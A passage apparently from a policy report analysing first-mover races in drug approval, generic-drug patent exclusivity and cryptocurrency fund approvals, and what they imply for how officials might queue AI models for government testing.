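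The first drug in a class also spends less time as the only one than it used to. The median time fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s. In the Tufts update, it was 2.3 years for classes that opened between 2005 and 2011.

Part of the change in the table comes from the data's cutoff date. DiMasi and Paquette counted only drugs approved by 2003, and they cite an estimate that drug development takes 10 to 15 years. A company that started copying a drug approved in 1996 could hardly have finished by then. The data therefore include few late imitators in the newer classes, whereas companies had decades to add drugs to the classes of the 1960s. DiMasi and Paquette argue, however, that few further drugs were likely in the newer classes, because a company has little reason to enter a class that already has several competitors.

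Overlapping development also does not prove that anyone hurried. Two companies might start from the same scientific discovery and each work at its own pace. And the drug industry, which critics have long accused of wasteful copying, helped pay for DiMasi and Faden's study, although the two researchers say they worked independently.

Even so, the order in which companies would reach the market was often undecided until late in development. In a substantial number of the newer classes, a drug approved later had entered human trials before the one approved first. DiMasi and Paquette also list approval dates, which show how often FDA review might have decided the order. The FDA approved the first two drugs within four months of each other in seven of the 72 classes. Six of those seven were among the 18 classes that opened between 1995 and 1998, so a four-month difference in review time could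 have changed which drug came first in a third of the newest classes. In one of the closest cases, the FDA approved two antibiotics, Biaxin and Zithromax, one day apart in 1991.

### What Regeneron and Sanofi bought for $67.5 million

In 2014 Sanofi and Regeneron paid $67 million to gain time in a race to sell a new kind of cholesterol drug, an antibody that blocks a protein called PCSK9. They were developing their drug together, and their rival Amgen was ahead. Fierce Biotech's *Sanofi, Regeneron pay $67M for a shortcut in the blockbuster PCSK9 race* reports that Amgen planned to apply for approval in the third quarter, while Sanofi and Regeneron expected to apply by the end of the year.

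Regeneron and Sanofi overtook Amgen with a priority review voucher. Under a 2012 law, a company that develops a treatment for a rare childhood disease can receive a voucher for a six-month review of another drug, instead of the standard ten months. The company may use the voucher or sell it. Regeneron (2014) announced that it had bought one from BioMarin for 67.5 million dollars and would split the cost equally with Sanofi.

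Amgen applied first, but Fortune's *Regeneron vaults ahead of Amgen in race to market cholesterol drug* (2015) gives the FDA's target dates as 24 July 2015 for Regeneron and Sanofi's drug, Praluent, and 27 August for Amgen's Repatha. With a standard review, Praluent's date would have been about 24 November. The voucher therefore moved Praluent's target date from about 89 days after Repatha's to 34 days before it.

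The buyers paid 16.9 million dollars for each month of earlier approval. If they cared only about being ahead of Amgen, they paid about 60 million dollars for each month of lead.

Régnier and Ridley's equation gives a rough estimate of what launching first instead of second was worth to Praluent. If the two drugs had the class to themselves and were promoted equally, Praluent's peak share would have been about 45 percent if it launched 89 days after Repatha, and about 54 percent if it launched 34 days before. In a class with sales of a billion dollars a year, those nine points would be worth about 90 million dollars in sales in the peak year. A few years of such sales could plausibly produce a profit of 67.5 million dollars.

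But nearly all of that gain comes from changing places, which is the least certain part of the estimate. The four months alone add only about 1.2 points, or $12 million in the peak year of a billion-dollar class. At that rate the buyers would take much longer to recover the price, although they also gained from starting to earn money four months sooner.

The lead did not secure the market for Praluent. American insurers mostly let pharmacy benefit managers choose which drugs to cover, and these managers bargain with drug companies for rebates. According to Regeneron (2025), a federal jury found that Amgen had broken competition law by tying rebates on two of its best-selling anti-inflammatory drugs to the managers' selection of Repatha as the only PCSK9 cholesterol drug they covered. In May 2025 the jury awarded Regeneron $135.6 million in compensation, about twice the price of the voucher,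 and another $271.2 million in punitive damages.

This makes the case a poor test of what a month's lead is worth. Praluent might have kept an advantage if Amgen had competed only on price and quality, or the two drugs might have ended up level anyway. The case does show that a large competitor with other popular products could go after an early rival's customers through the few organizations that decide for millions of patients.

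Voucher prices rose quickly all the same. Gilead paid $125 million for one, which it used for a possible HIV treatment. Sanofi then bought another for $245 million, or about $61 million for each month saved. RAPS's *Sanofi bets nearly a quarter billion on voucher* points out that this made sense only for a drug that would earn more than $245 million in extra profit by arriving early. Sanofi bought it while the FDA was still reviewing Praluent, so the company could not yet know whether the first voucher had paid off.

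A voucher also does not guarantee approval. RAPS's *Sanofi redeems 245m priority review voucher* reports that by the time Sanofi used its second one, on a combined diabetes drug, companies had used four of the nine vouchers in existence, and only one of the drugs, Praluent, had been approved. The FDA had rejected an earlier application from Novartis.

Unlike a queue, a voucher can let a company that applies later get a decision first. Regeneron and Sanofi caught up without cutting their trials short because they bought a voucher that shortened their review by four months. For a company that is slightly behind, this option removes one reason to submit weak evidence early. But Amgen lost the benefit of having applied first. A leader that expects a rival to buy a voucher has to build a bigger lead or buy one too, and if both companies use one, they have both spent money to end up in their original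 order.

### How far the drug figures apply to AI models

The June restrictions cut Claude Fable 5's time on general sale before GPT-5.6 from 17 days to 11. At Régnier and Ridley's rate of 0.9 points per quarter, losing those six days would have reduced Anthropic's market share by a negligible 0.06 points. If officials had delayed only Anthropic, so that OpenAI came first, the same equation would predict a loss of about eight points.

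The first of these results depends on measuring leads in calendar time, which may be the wrong measure for AI. New drugs have averaged 11 to 12 years of effective patent life, while an AI model may have a successor within months. If a model sells for six months, 17 days is about 9 percent of its commercial life. The same fraction of a drug's patent life is about 13 months, and a second drug delayed that long loses about 4 percentage points of peak market share.

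Which comparison is better depends on why early products do well. Berndt and Pindyck, who studied the same ulcer drugs, examined whether doctors and patients treat a drug's popularity as evidence that it is safe and effective. If they do, one drug can dominate even if it is not the best. Doctors need years of experience with a drug before it gains that kind of reputation, and an AI model with a short commercial life would leave its developer little time to benefit from one.

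A company can also compare two AI models by running both on its own work in an afternoon, whereas a doctor learns about a drug slowly, from one patient after another. If customers can switch models easily, a better model released later should overtake the leader much faster than the four and a half years Zantac needed, and the first model's market share should reflect its quality more closely. This prediction is inferred from how the products work, and it would fail if customers had built software around one model or signed long contracts for it.

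Contracts may matter as much for AI as they did for Praluent. A developer that sells mainly to large organizations is in a similar position to a drug company dealing with a pharmacy benefit manager, because a few buyers choose for many users. If several such buyers are about to choose a supplier, two weeks could decide who gets the contract. At other times, two weeks might make almost no difference. Average figures like Régnier and Ridley's don't reflect this variation, but a developer negotiating with officials over a release date would know whether buyers were about to choose.

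AI developers can also learn from flaws in a rival's earlier model, as drug companies could from Tagamet's side effects. The first widely available model with a new capability is the one that outsiders test hardest, and researchers found the bypass in Fable 5 within days of its launch. A follower can check its own model for the same weakness before anyone else does. Drug companies had years to use what doctors learned from a pioneer, but an AI developer a few weeks behind would have to find and fix the weakness in that time, or launch with it.

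## The race to file for generic drug exclusivity

In the United States, the first company to challenge a brand-name drug's patents with a generic copy can receive 180 days in which the FDA approves no other challenger's copy. Congress created this reward in the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984. Its history is a guide to what companies do when a regulator gives a valuable advantage to whoever files first.

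### How the 180 days work

To get approval, a generic company has to show that its product has the same active ingredient as the brand company's drug and that the body absorbs it in the same way, but it does not have to repeat the brand company's clinical trials. If the brand company still has patents on the drug, the generic company can either wait for them to expire or declare that they are invalid or that its product does not infringe them. Lawyers call this declaration a Paragraph IV certification, after its place in the law.

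The brand company then has 45 days to sue. If it does, the FDA cannot approve the generic for up to 30 months unless the generic company wins sooner. Hemphill and Sampat (2025) explain in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* that Congress added a reward because a company that defeats a patent opens the market to every other generic company too, so each would prefer that another pay for the lawsuit.

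During the 180 days, the first challenger competes only with the brand company. However, the brand company may also sell its own generic version, as LexisNexis' *Hatch-Waxman Pre-Suit Considerations from the Generic Perspective* notes.

A hypothetical drug with brand sales of $1 billion a year shows how much the 180 days can be worth. A lone generic sells at a 40 percent discount, as in an example by Hemphill and Sampat. A second generic lowers the price to about half the brand's, which is what the FDA found for drugs sold between 1999 and 2004, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Approves More Generic Drugs but Competition Still Lags* (2019). The other assumptions are that generics replace the brand in 80 percent of prescriptions, that ten generics would lower the price to 20 percent of the brand's, and that the drug costs 10 percent of the brand price to make.

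| Generic makers on the market | Generic price, as a share of the brand price | Profit per maker in 180 days, before legal costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $197 million |
| 2 | 50% | $79 million |
| 10 | 20% | $4 million |

The first filer makes $197 million while it sells the only generic. If nine other companies then enter, it makes about $4 million in each 180-day period after that. A company that files one day later makes only the $4 million per period. If the brand company launches its own generic at the start, the first filer makes about $79 million during its exclusive period.

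The payoff for most drugs is much smaller than this. The economists Matthew Higgins and Stuart Graham put the average payoff at $60 million and the cost of the lawsuit at $5 to $10 million, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Suggests Patent Challenges Reduce Drug Innovation and Output* (2009). Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Patent challenge and generic entry*, estimate an average profit of only $5.7 million, slightly less than the $6.04 million fixed cost of entering with a challenge. Their estimate is rough because they extrapolated national sales from sales to Medicaid patients, but it would help explain why companies leave many patents unchallenged.

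### Camping outside the FDA

At first, the FDA gave exclusivity only to a company that filed first, was sued and won. Just three applicants qualified between 1984 and 1998. Courts rejected the FDA's interpretation in 1998, and from then on a company could qualify without winning a lawsuit, by being the first to submit a "substantially complete" application with a challenge. By July 2003, more than 60 applications had received exclusivity, according to FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003). (An ANDA is an abbreviated new drug application, the kind that generic companies submit.)

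Companies often knew exactly when they could first file. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the law allows challenges starting four years after the brand's approval. When a brand company gets a new patent on an existing drug, it has 30 days to report the patent to the FDA, so generic companies often prepared to file on the thirtieth day. Their representatives began lining up outside an FDA building, and some camped there for more than three weeks. The property's owners, worried about safety and liability, eventually banned the lines.

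In its July 2003 guidance, the FDA said there was "no public health reason" to reward a company for filing minutes or seconds before another. It would treat every company that filed a valid challenge on the first day as a first applicant. The FDA preferred this to a lottery, or to mailroom time stamps that might lead to disputes over video evidence. Companies could now also send their applications by post or courier.

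First applicants share a single 180-day period. If one company starts selling and the FDA approves another 100 days later, the second has 80 days left. Companies that filed on later days must wait until the period ends. Congress substantially changed the exclusivity rules later in 2003, as *The Law of 180-Day Exclusivity* (2016) recounts, but same-day filers still share the period.

The guidance removed the reason to queue, since a company that filed at closing time had as good a claim as one that had camped for weeks. But companies still had to file on the right day. In February 2004 the FDA said that eight first-time generics might qualify for shared exclusivity, according to Pink Sheet's *"Shared Exclusivity" Could Apply To Eight First-Time Generics, FDA Says* (2004). Mondaq's *Five 5 Ten 10 Year Data Exclusivity for New Drugs* reports that it was once common for only one company to file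 on the first permitted day, but that "many dozen" often do now.

The numbers in FDA's *Paragraph IV Patent Certifications* (2025) are lower but still large for some drugs. Eight companies filed first for the antipsychotic Abilify in November 2006, and 25 did for the blood thinner Eliquis on 28 December 2016, exactly four years after the brand's approval. Many other drugs had only one first filer, so large groups seem to file first mainly for bestsellers.

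It can make sense for 25 companies to compete for a share of one exclusive period, because a company doesn't know in advance how many others will file or be ready to launch, and if it files a day late, it cannot enter until the period is over. Sharing does reduce what each company earns. In the example above, ten companies that launched together would make only $4 million each during the exclusive period, which might not cover their legal costs.

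### Did the reward bring more and earlier challenges?

Generic companies have challenged patents on about 21 percent of the drugs approved between 1985 and 1987, 55 percent of those approved between 2000 and 2002, and nearly 80 percent between 2005 and 2010. Hemphill and Sampat also found that challenges spiked four years after a drug's approval, the earliest the law allows them for drugs with new active ingredients.

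The automatic block on generic approval normally lasts until seven and a half years after the brand's approval, whether a company files after four years or five, so it gives companies little reason to file at four. An early filer might get a court ruling sooner, but its clearest gain is a claim to the 180 days.

The growth in challenges is weaker evidence, because there were also more patents to challenge. The median drug approved between 1985 and 1987 had one listed patent, compared with seven for drugs approved between 2012 and 2014. Using a model of companies' decisions, Zhang and Zhao estimate that exclusivity alone raises the share of generic applications with a challenge from 10.3 to 14.4 percent. Extending the exclusivity period to two years would raise the share only to 15.4 percent, partly because longer exclusivity attracts more competitors for first place, which lowers each company's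 expected reward.

Higgins and Graham argued in 2009 that the law encouraged too many patent challenges. They counted 749 lawsuits over 243 brand-name products since 2001, and blamed the challenges for part of the decline in new drugs. The FDA approved an average of 35 new compounds a year from 1996 to 2001, but 20 a year from 2002 to 2007.

That decline could have had many other causes. Hemphill and Sampat (2012), in *Evergreening, patent challenges, and effective market life in pharmaceuticals*, found that challenges rose slightly over a decade and early challenges rose more sharply, but the time brand-name drugs spent on the market before generics arrived barely changed. Generic companies mostly challenged weaker patents and those that expired late. Brand companies won 92 percent of final judgments on active-ingredient patents, but only 32 percent on other patents. The challenges therefore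 seem mainly to have cancelled out the extra patents brand companies had collected.

Some companies may also challenge strong patents because they are afraid of missing out, as in the model by Choi and colleagues. A company might prefer to wait until the main patent expires, but if it expects a rival to challenge that patent, it would lose the exclusivity by waiting. Hemphill and Sampat suggest this is one reason the main patents on lucrative drugs attract more challenges.

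Durvasula and Ouellette (2026) estimate in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* that this litigation cost roughly $2 to $4 billion a year by the mid-2010s, while the average drug's time without generic competition stayed about the same.

### Did companies file before they were ready?

A company in a hurry might submit a weak application and fix it later. The law limits this by requiring a substantially complete application. Since 2003, a first filer can also lose its exclusivity if it does not get tentative approval in time, normally within 30 months. Tentative approval means the product meets the FDA's standards but patents or other exclusivities still prevent its sale.

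Chahal, Patel and Shimer (2021), in *Marketing of First Generic Drugs Approved by U.S. FDA*, studied 687 generics that were the first of their kind approved between 2010 and mid-2017. Of these, 308 came from companies that were the first to file a patent challenge, and 87 of the 308 had missed the deadline for tentative approval on at least one product. In another 54 cases, a later filer won approval first because the first filer had forfeited its exclusivity.

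More than a quarter of these first filers took longer than the law allowed. Some may have submitted weak applications, but slow FDA reviews could also have caused delays. Chahal and colleagues did not compare the first filers' applications with later ones, so their figures cannot show whether racing made applications worse. Racing probably did less harm to the drugs, since the FDA does not approve a generic until it matches the brand-name drug.

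### When the first filer does not launch

Under the 1984 law, the 180 days began when the first filer started selling or when a court ruled against the patent, whichever came first. Since the 2003 changes, only a launch starts the 180 days. A first filer that wins approval but does not launch can therefore keep later challengers off the market, a practice known as parking the exclusivity.

The brand company can afford to pay for this. In the earlier example, the first filer makes $197 million in its 180 days, while the brand company loses about $355 million in profit, assuming its drug costs the same to make. If the brand company pays the generic company $250 million to stay off the market for those months, both are better off. Their combined gain of $158 million comes from buyers, who would otherwise have paid less.

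Such a payment works largely because the next generic company cannot enter immediately. Later filers must wait behind the first, and they have less reason to fight because they cannot get the exclusivity themselves. *Paying for Delay* (Hemphill, 2006) therefore treats these settlements as a problem with the design of the law as well as a matter for antitrust enforcement.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that large, unexplained payments of this kind can violate antitrust law. Direct cash payments have since become much rarer, but companies can settle in other ways, such as a promise by the brand company not to sell its own generic during the 180 days. In the example, that promise is worth $118 million to the first filer, the difference between having the generic market to itself and sharing it. Of 76 settlements between brand companies and first generic companies in the 2016 fiscal year, 73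 restricted when the generic could go on sale.

Chahal and colleagues found that only 50 percent of generics with exclusivity were on sale within six months of approval, compared with 69 percent of those whose makers had filed later and were not eligible for it. They had expected exclusivity to speed up launches, because companies would want to start earning from it. Only 38 percent of generics whose makers had settled or dropped a lawsuit were on sale within six months, compared with 65 percent of those whose cases went to judgment.

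These comparisons may overstate the harm from settlements, because generic companies with weak cases may be more likely to settle and would have had to wait anyway. Even so, a reward meant to bring generics to market sooner did not ensure a quick launch.

The 2003 changes were supposed to prevent parking by taking exclusivity away from companies that fail to launch in time. In the FDA study, 104 first filers had lost some or all of their exclusivity by the time of approval or were at risk of losing it. Failure to launch was a reason in only one case. The launch deadline has little force after a settlement because it usually depends on a court ruling against the patent, which the settlement avoids. A later filer can trigger the deadline by winning its own case, but it gets no exclusive period for doing so.

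In 2017, Congress set a stricter rule for drugs that have too little generic competition and no patents blocking new generics. The first company to win approval can get 180 days of exclusivity, but it loses them if it does not launch within 75 days of approval. Until it launches, the FDA can keep approving rivals. Half of the products with this exclusivity were on sale within 2.5 days of approval, and three quarters within 9.5 days. These companies had no patent lawsuits to settle, so the comparison with patent challenges is imperfect.

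A Trump administration budget proposal would have started the 180-day exclusivity period for patent challengers once a second generic was ready for approval, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Gives Directions On Navigating Generic 180-Day Exclusivity Maze*. AAM, the generic industry's trade association, argues in *Hatch Waxman 180 Day Exclusivity Incentive Accelerates Patient Access First Generics* (2024) that making the reward smaller or less predictable would lead to fewer challenges. That is probably true, but the effect may be modest. Starting the period earlier would remove only part of the reward, and Zhang and Zhao estimate that even abolishing exclusivity would lower the challenge rate by less than a third.

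### Queues and shared places in AI review

American officials have not offered any AI developer a period without competitors, but a place at the front of a testing queue could have a similar effect. The generic companies' behaviour suggests that developers would submit a model as soon as officials would accept it as complete. Early submissions could do more harm than early generic filings did, because an AI model submitted early may be less safe as well as less well documented. The law also set a date before which generic companies could not file, and AI developers might not have such a limit.

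Officials could adapt the same-day rule by treating all models submitted within a longer period as tied. Suppose the periods are calendar quarters, and one developer plans to submit on 1 June and another on 1 August. The second developer can no longer get ahead by submitting on 31 May. It could tie by submitting on 30 June, but it would give up a month of work on its model. A developer that expected to finish on 3 July would still have a strong reason to rush to submit by 30 June.

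Even if two developers share first place, the same number of testers must evaluate both models. If each model needs three months of one team's time, a team that divides its time equally between them will take six months to finish both. If the team tests one after the other and officials release each model when it passes, one will still come out first. Officials could draw lots for the order, or hold the first model and release both on the same date, as American regulators have done with cryptocurrency funds.

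A shared place might also attract too many submissions. The 25 companies that filed for Eliquis on the same day had to prepare substantially complete applications and risk being sued. If AI developers could claim a place by submitting an unfinished model, many might do so just to avoid being left behind, which would give the testers more work.

Whatever order officials review models in, a developer should not be able to block others while it repairs its model. In June 2026, officials rejected Anthropic's first fixes for Claude Fable 5. If a single team had been reviewing models strictly in order, GPT-5.6 would have had to wait while Anthropic tried again. A rule like the one Congress adopted for generics in 2017 would let the team move on to the next model until the first developer was ready. It would also stop a developer still earning well from an older model from delaying its rivals by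 leaving a testing slot unused.

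## Staggered and simultaneous approval of cryptocurrency funds

In 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let companies launch the first bitcoin funds one at a time. In 2023 and 2024 it cleared cryptocurrency funds in groups, each on a single day. The funds within each group were nearly identical, so the effect of timing is easier to separate from the effect of quality than it is with drugs. In 2021 a company that launched three days before its first rival took more than 90 percent of the market. In 2024 ten bitcoin funds launched together, and BlackRock's soon became the largest, although BlackRock had applied years after some of the others.

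An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade like stocks. A bitcoin futures fund holds contracts tied to bitcoin's price at a later date, while a spot fund holds bitcoin itself. Spot bitcoin funds all follow the same price, so an investor has little reason to prefer one over another, apart from its fee, reputation or how easily its shares trade.

### A 75-day clock and a three-day lead

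The SEC had turned down bitcoin ETFs for eight years when its chair, Gary Gensler, hinted in August 2021 that it might accept funds based on futures. Invesco and ProShares applied within days, according to Blockworks' *Invesco, ProShares Plan to Launch Bitcoin Futures-Based ETFs*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Effective date of post-effective amendments filed by certain registered investment companies* (2019), a registered company's filing to add a new fund takes effect 75 days after it is filed. The SEC could still ask a company to change or withdraw its application, as Mika explained in *Bitcoin ETFs May Come Next Week* (2021).

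The filing date therefore largely set the earliest launch date, and five companies applied within two weeks.

| Company | Filed in 2021 | 75th day |
|---|---|---|
| ProShares | 4 August | 18 October |
| Invesco | 4 August | 18 October |
| VanEck | 9 August | 23 October |
| Valkyrie | 11 August | 25 October |
| Galaxy | 18 August | 1 November |
| AdvisorShares | 20 August | 3 November |
| Bitwise | 14 September | 28 November |

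ProShares launched on 19 October and Valkyrie on 22 October. Filing dates do not fully explain this order. Invesco had filed on the same day as ProShares but did not launch with it, and Valkyrie launched before VanEck, which had filed two days before Valkyrie. The funds' permitted holdings may have mattered too. Valkyrie's fund could hold only futures, whereas ProShares and Invesco had reserved the right to buy foreign funds that held bitcoin directly. Mika thought this right might worry regulators.

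Choosing the wrong legal route delayed approval far more than filing a few days late. Teucrium applied for a bitcoin futures fund in May 2021, more than two months before ProShares, but under a law without the 75-day clock. The SEC approved its fund in April 2022.

ProShares' fund held $1.1 billion after two days, according to Bloomberg News' *ProShares Bitcoin ETF tops US$1B assets in just 2 days* (2021). No ETF had reached a billion dollars so quickly. Twenty-one months later, Valkyrie's fund had $30 million, according to Blockworks' *Grayscale to SEC*. Three other fund companies later said in a letter that ProShares had over 90 percent of the market, according to Day's *VanEck, 21Shares Ask SEC to Reinstate First-to-File Approval* (2025).

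Régnier and Ridley's drug equation would give the first of two products launched this close together only about 54 percent of the market. The split may be more lopsided for funds because heavily traded funds are cheaper to buy and sell, which attracts more traders. A lead of a few days can then reinforce itself. But ProShares was also much more established than Valkyrie, so its three-day lead probably does not explain the whole gap.

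In Qi's model, a 90 percent share for the leader would move its launch time from 2.40 to 0.08, with quality of only 8 percent. The fund companies could not rush their launches like that because they had to sit through the waiting period and meet standard listing requirements, so they hurried to file instead.

### How the SEC moved to a common date

The change began with funds based on futures for ether, the second-best-known cryptocurrency. Several companies applied in May 2023 and withdrew when the SEC asked them to. In late July a small company, Volatility Shares, applied again. It refused to withdraw, according to a source cited in Schwartz's *The surprising reason behind the recent influx of Ether futures ETF applications* (2023). SEC staff then told other companies that they were ready to review applications. One of those companies told Schwartz it would not have refiled if SEC staff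 had not called.

Volatility Shares gained no lead by filing first. On 2 October, fewer than 75 days after the first July filing, the SEC let nine funds from six companies go ahead together, as Brewster (2023) reported in *SEC Approves 9 Ether Futures ETFs*. ETF Trends (2023) linked the timing to fears of a government shutdown, which may have given the SEC a practical reason to hurry.

Demand was so low that these launches provide little evidence about competition. All the new funds together traded about $6.5 million on the first day, compared with about $550 million for ProShares' bitcoin fund in 2021, according to ETF Trends.

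Spot bitcoin funds followed three months later. Each needed SEC approval both for a stock exchange to list it and for the registration statement that describes it to investors. In August 2023 a court had ruled that the SEC acted arbitrarily when it rejected Grayscale's spot fund but accepted futures funds. On 10 January 2024 the SEC approved listings for eleven spot funds and cleared ten of their registrations, according to Steptoe's *What Does the BTC ETP Approval Mean for the SEC's Regulatory Approach*. Trading began the next day.

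The SEC approved eight spot ether funds on 23 May 2024. It had 240 days to decide on each application, and its deadline for VanEck's was that day, according to Blockworks' *SEC should let VanEck launch its ether ETF first, firm exec says*. VanEck had applied in September 2023, while Bitwise's and Franklin's applications have 2024 file numbers. The SEC therefore met the first applicant's deadline and approved later applicants ahead of theirs.

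With this approach, a slow follower cannot delay anyone, as it could if officials held the leader until its rivals were ready. But officials have less time to examine the followers. The SEC seems to have held the leader back to some extent with ether funds, too. The funds still needed registration approval, and VanEck expected to launch first if the SEC followed its normal procedure, according to Axios' *Who's on first in the ether ETF race* (2024). The funds launched together in July.

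### Was equal treatment the official reason?

Before 2024, the idea that the SEC wanted to avoid favouring one company came mainly from observers. An analyst told Mika in 2021 that regulators were trying to avoid giving one company a first-mover advantage, because they would then appear to be picking winners. The SEC did not act on this concern at the time, since it let ProShares go first.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2024), the SEC order that approved the spot bitcoin funds, does not give equal treatment as a reason. All eleven final applications are dated 5 January, five days before approval, and the SEC needed "good cause" to approve them less than 30 days after publishing notice of them. The cause stated in the order is that the latest changes raised no new regulatory issues and helped the SEC evaluate the applications.

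SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda did not believe this. The changes included a restriction, new to commodity funds, on how large traders could exchange bitcoin for fund shares. In *Statement Regarding the Commission's Approval of Proposed Rule Changes*, Uyeda accused the SEC of disguising its real motive, which he said was to stop the first fund from taking most of investors' money. He thought that motive was legitimate and wanted the SEC to state it openly.

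On the same day, Gensler wrote in *Statement on the Approval of Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products* that reviewing ten registrations simultaneously would "help create a level playing field for issuers". Equal treatment was therefore a stated reason for one of the two approvals and an inference about the other.

James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, asked the SEC not to delay innovators for the benefit of "free-riding copycats". In a footnote to its May ether order, the SEC (2024) replied that approving all the funds at once would foster competition by giving investors several to choose from.

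### Lower fees, and a different winner

Companies competed on price when their funds were due to launch on the same day. In filings shortly before the bitcoin funds launched, ARK and 21Shares cut the planned annual fee on their joint fund from 0.80 to 0.21 percent of assets, and BlackRock cut its fee from 0.30 to 0.25 percent. *ETF Launches* (Bell, 2021) reports that ProShares charged 0.95 percent for its futures fund in 2021. That fee was higher partly because a futures fund has to keep replacing contracts as they expire. But the cuts just before the bitcoin launch look like a response to rivals launching the same morning.

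The market still became concentrated. BlackRock's fund became the largest and held roughly half of the money in American spot bitcoin funds by mid-2025. That was a smaller share than ProShares had of the futures market, but far more than the tenth it would have had under an equal split. BlackRock's ether fund also became the largest of its group. VanEck, which first applied for a bitcoin fund in 2018, ranked sixth of ten in May 2024.

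BlackRock managed $3.4 trillion in ETFs by 2025, nearly 30 percent of the American total, compared with VanEck's $89 billion. Financial advisers and brokers knew BlackRock's products, and investors who see ten nearly identical funds may choose a familiar name. Axios called the common launch date "hardly an equalizing move" for this reason.

In Qi's model, companies have no reason to preempt each other when they get equal shares. The bitcoin launch suggests that a common approval date can also remove that reason when shares are unequal. BlackRock got a large share without being first, and no rival could have gained a lead by finishing its paperwork a week earlier. A common date weakens the release race whenever a company's share does not depend on when it submits, even if one company is almost certain to win.

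### The companies that lost their place

Companies' views on fairness seem to have depended on their place in the queue. In July 2023, a month after BlackRock applied for its bitcoin fund, Grayscale asked the SEC to approve all the funds at the same time. Blockworks reported that Matthew Sigel, VanEck's head of digital assets research, wanted the same. In May 2024, when VanEck was first in line for an ether fund, Sigel urged the SEC to "respect the queue".

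In June 2025, VanEck, 21Shares and Canary Capital wrote to the SEC asking it to return to approving funds in the order they were filed. They argued that large companies wait for small ones to apply, then submit similar applications and launch on the same day. They also said this practice weakened the incentive for original research, according to CryptoSlate's *Stalling first-mover advantage*. The ETF commentator Nate Geraci agreed that simultaneous approval encouraged large companies to copy, according to Markets Media's *SEC Asked to Return to First-to-File, First-to-Approve for ETFs*.

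In the bitcoin approval, one company's work helped its rivals. The SEC had long rejected spot funds because it feared that someone could manipulate bitcoin's price without being noticed. ARK's application included an analysis showing that spot and futures prices moved closely together. The SEC repeated the analysis with more detailed data and found an hourly correlation of at least 98.4 percent. It concluded that manipulation of bitcoin would probably also affect futures prices, which a regulated exchange was already monitoring, and it approved all eleven funds on that basis.

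ARK's rivals therefore benefited from evidence ARK had supplied. This probably cost ARK little, since anyone could buy the price data. Unclear requirements may have wasted more effort. Uyeda complained that applicants had spent years trying to meet a different test, which the SEC had made virtually impossible to pass.

It is less clear that common approval dates stopped companies from preparing early. Dozens of cryptocurrency funds were awaiting a decision in September 2025, according to The Block's *SEC approves new exchange listing standards fast-tracking crypto ETF listings* (2025), even though filing first had brought no lead in two earlier rounds of spot fund approvals. Some of those applications may have been copies. A company also needed an application under review to join the next group, so it had a reason to file in time for that group even if it gained nothing by being first. Generic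 drug companies had a similar reason to file on the first permitted day.

### General standards bring back the race to file

On 17 September 2025 the SEC approved standards that let exchanges list qualifying cryptocurrency funds without asking permission for each one. One test is whether the cryptocurrency trades on a market that belongs to a group whose members share information about suspicious trading. According to The Block, the change could cut the time to list a fund to as little as 75 days. It also cleared the way for funds holding Solana, XRP and Dogecoin, and Solana funds were among those that launched soon afterwards. By September 2026 American investors could buy funds covering a range of cryptocurrencies, and spot bitcoin funds alone held just under $100 billion, according to the Crypto Council for Innovation's *CCI Comment Letter Re SEC Request for Comment on Novel ETFs* (2026).

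The new standards work much like a fixed standard, but a fund still needs an effective registration statement before it can trade (Mondaq, *Setting the Generic Standard*). SEC staff could therefore still coordinate several launches by clearing the registrations together, as they did in 2024.

In June 2026 the SEC asked for public comment on unusual ETFs, including whether competition to be first was producing rushed or incomplete filings. Its questions about waiting periods mainly concern funds registered as investment companies, such as the futures funds of 2021, rather than spot cryptocurrency funds. According to Chapman's *SEC Requests Public Comment on Novel ETFs* (2026), the SEC also asked about companies that reuse a registered but unused fund to get a shorter wait. A change to an existing fund takes effect after 60 days, while a new fund takes 75.

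Suppose a company files for a new kind of fund on 1 March and can launch it 75 days later, on 15 May. A rival reads the public filing, copies the idea and amends an unused fund it already has on 2 March. The rival has to wait only 60 days, so it can launch on 1 May, two weeks before the company it copied. Fixed waiting periods can therefore favor an imitator when they differ between applicants.

One remedy the SEC raised was to keep filings private for part of the 75 days. The Block's *Crypto firms urge SEC to speed ETF reviews and allow confidential draft* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency companies want confidential drafts, but the broker Charles Schwab wants any filing made public at least 75 days before the fund takes effect. Schwab's condition would give investors time to examine a fund but also leave time for the copy in the example to launch first. The SEC could prevent this by making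 both waiting periods 75 days.

### How far this applies to AI models

Racing could do little to lower the quality of a bitcoin fund, which is cheap to prepare and does almost the same thing whoever runs it. A badly run fund also mainly harms its own investors. An AI developer, by contrast, can gain weeks by skipping safety tests, and people who never use its model may be harmed as a result. The funds are therefore good evidence that a common approval date shifts competition from filing dates to price and brand, but almost no evidence that developers would use the extra time to make their models safer.

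Simultaneous approval could also favor well-known AI developers. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can offer them a new model on the first day, while a smaller developer that finished earlier would lose its chance to win customers before the larger one arrived. However, a small AI developer can compete by offering a better model, whereas VanEck's fund held the same asset as its competitors' funds.

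Officials might also want AI developers to copy one another more than fund companies do. If Anthropic works out with government testers how to block a dangerous kind of request, the public is safer when OpenAI can use the method too. But the first developer bears most of the cost of finding it, and a common release date removes the lead that might have helped it recover that cost.

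## A fixed clock and a fixed standard: drug deadlines and Covid-19 vaccines

When the 75-day clock for new investment funds runs out, the applicant can go ahead. Since 1992, the FDA has instead had to answer new drug applications by a set date, but it can reject them. For Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, it set no date and published a list of the evidence every company had to supply.

### What the 1992 deadlines did to approval times

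The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications and, in return, set goals for how fast it did so. The agency had to act on 90 percent of priority drugs within six months and 90 percent of standard drugs within 12 months. A 1997 law cut the deadline for standard drugs to 10 months. If the agency missed the goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the fees had helped the agency enlarge its review staff by 77 percent, to about 2,300.

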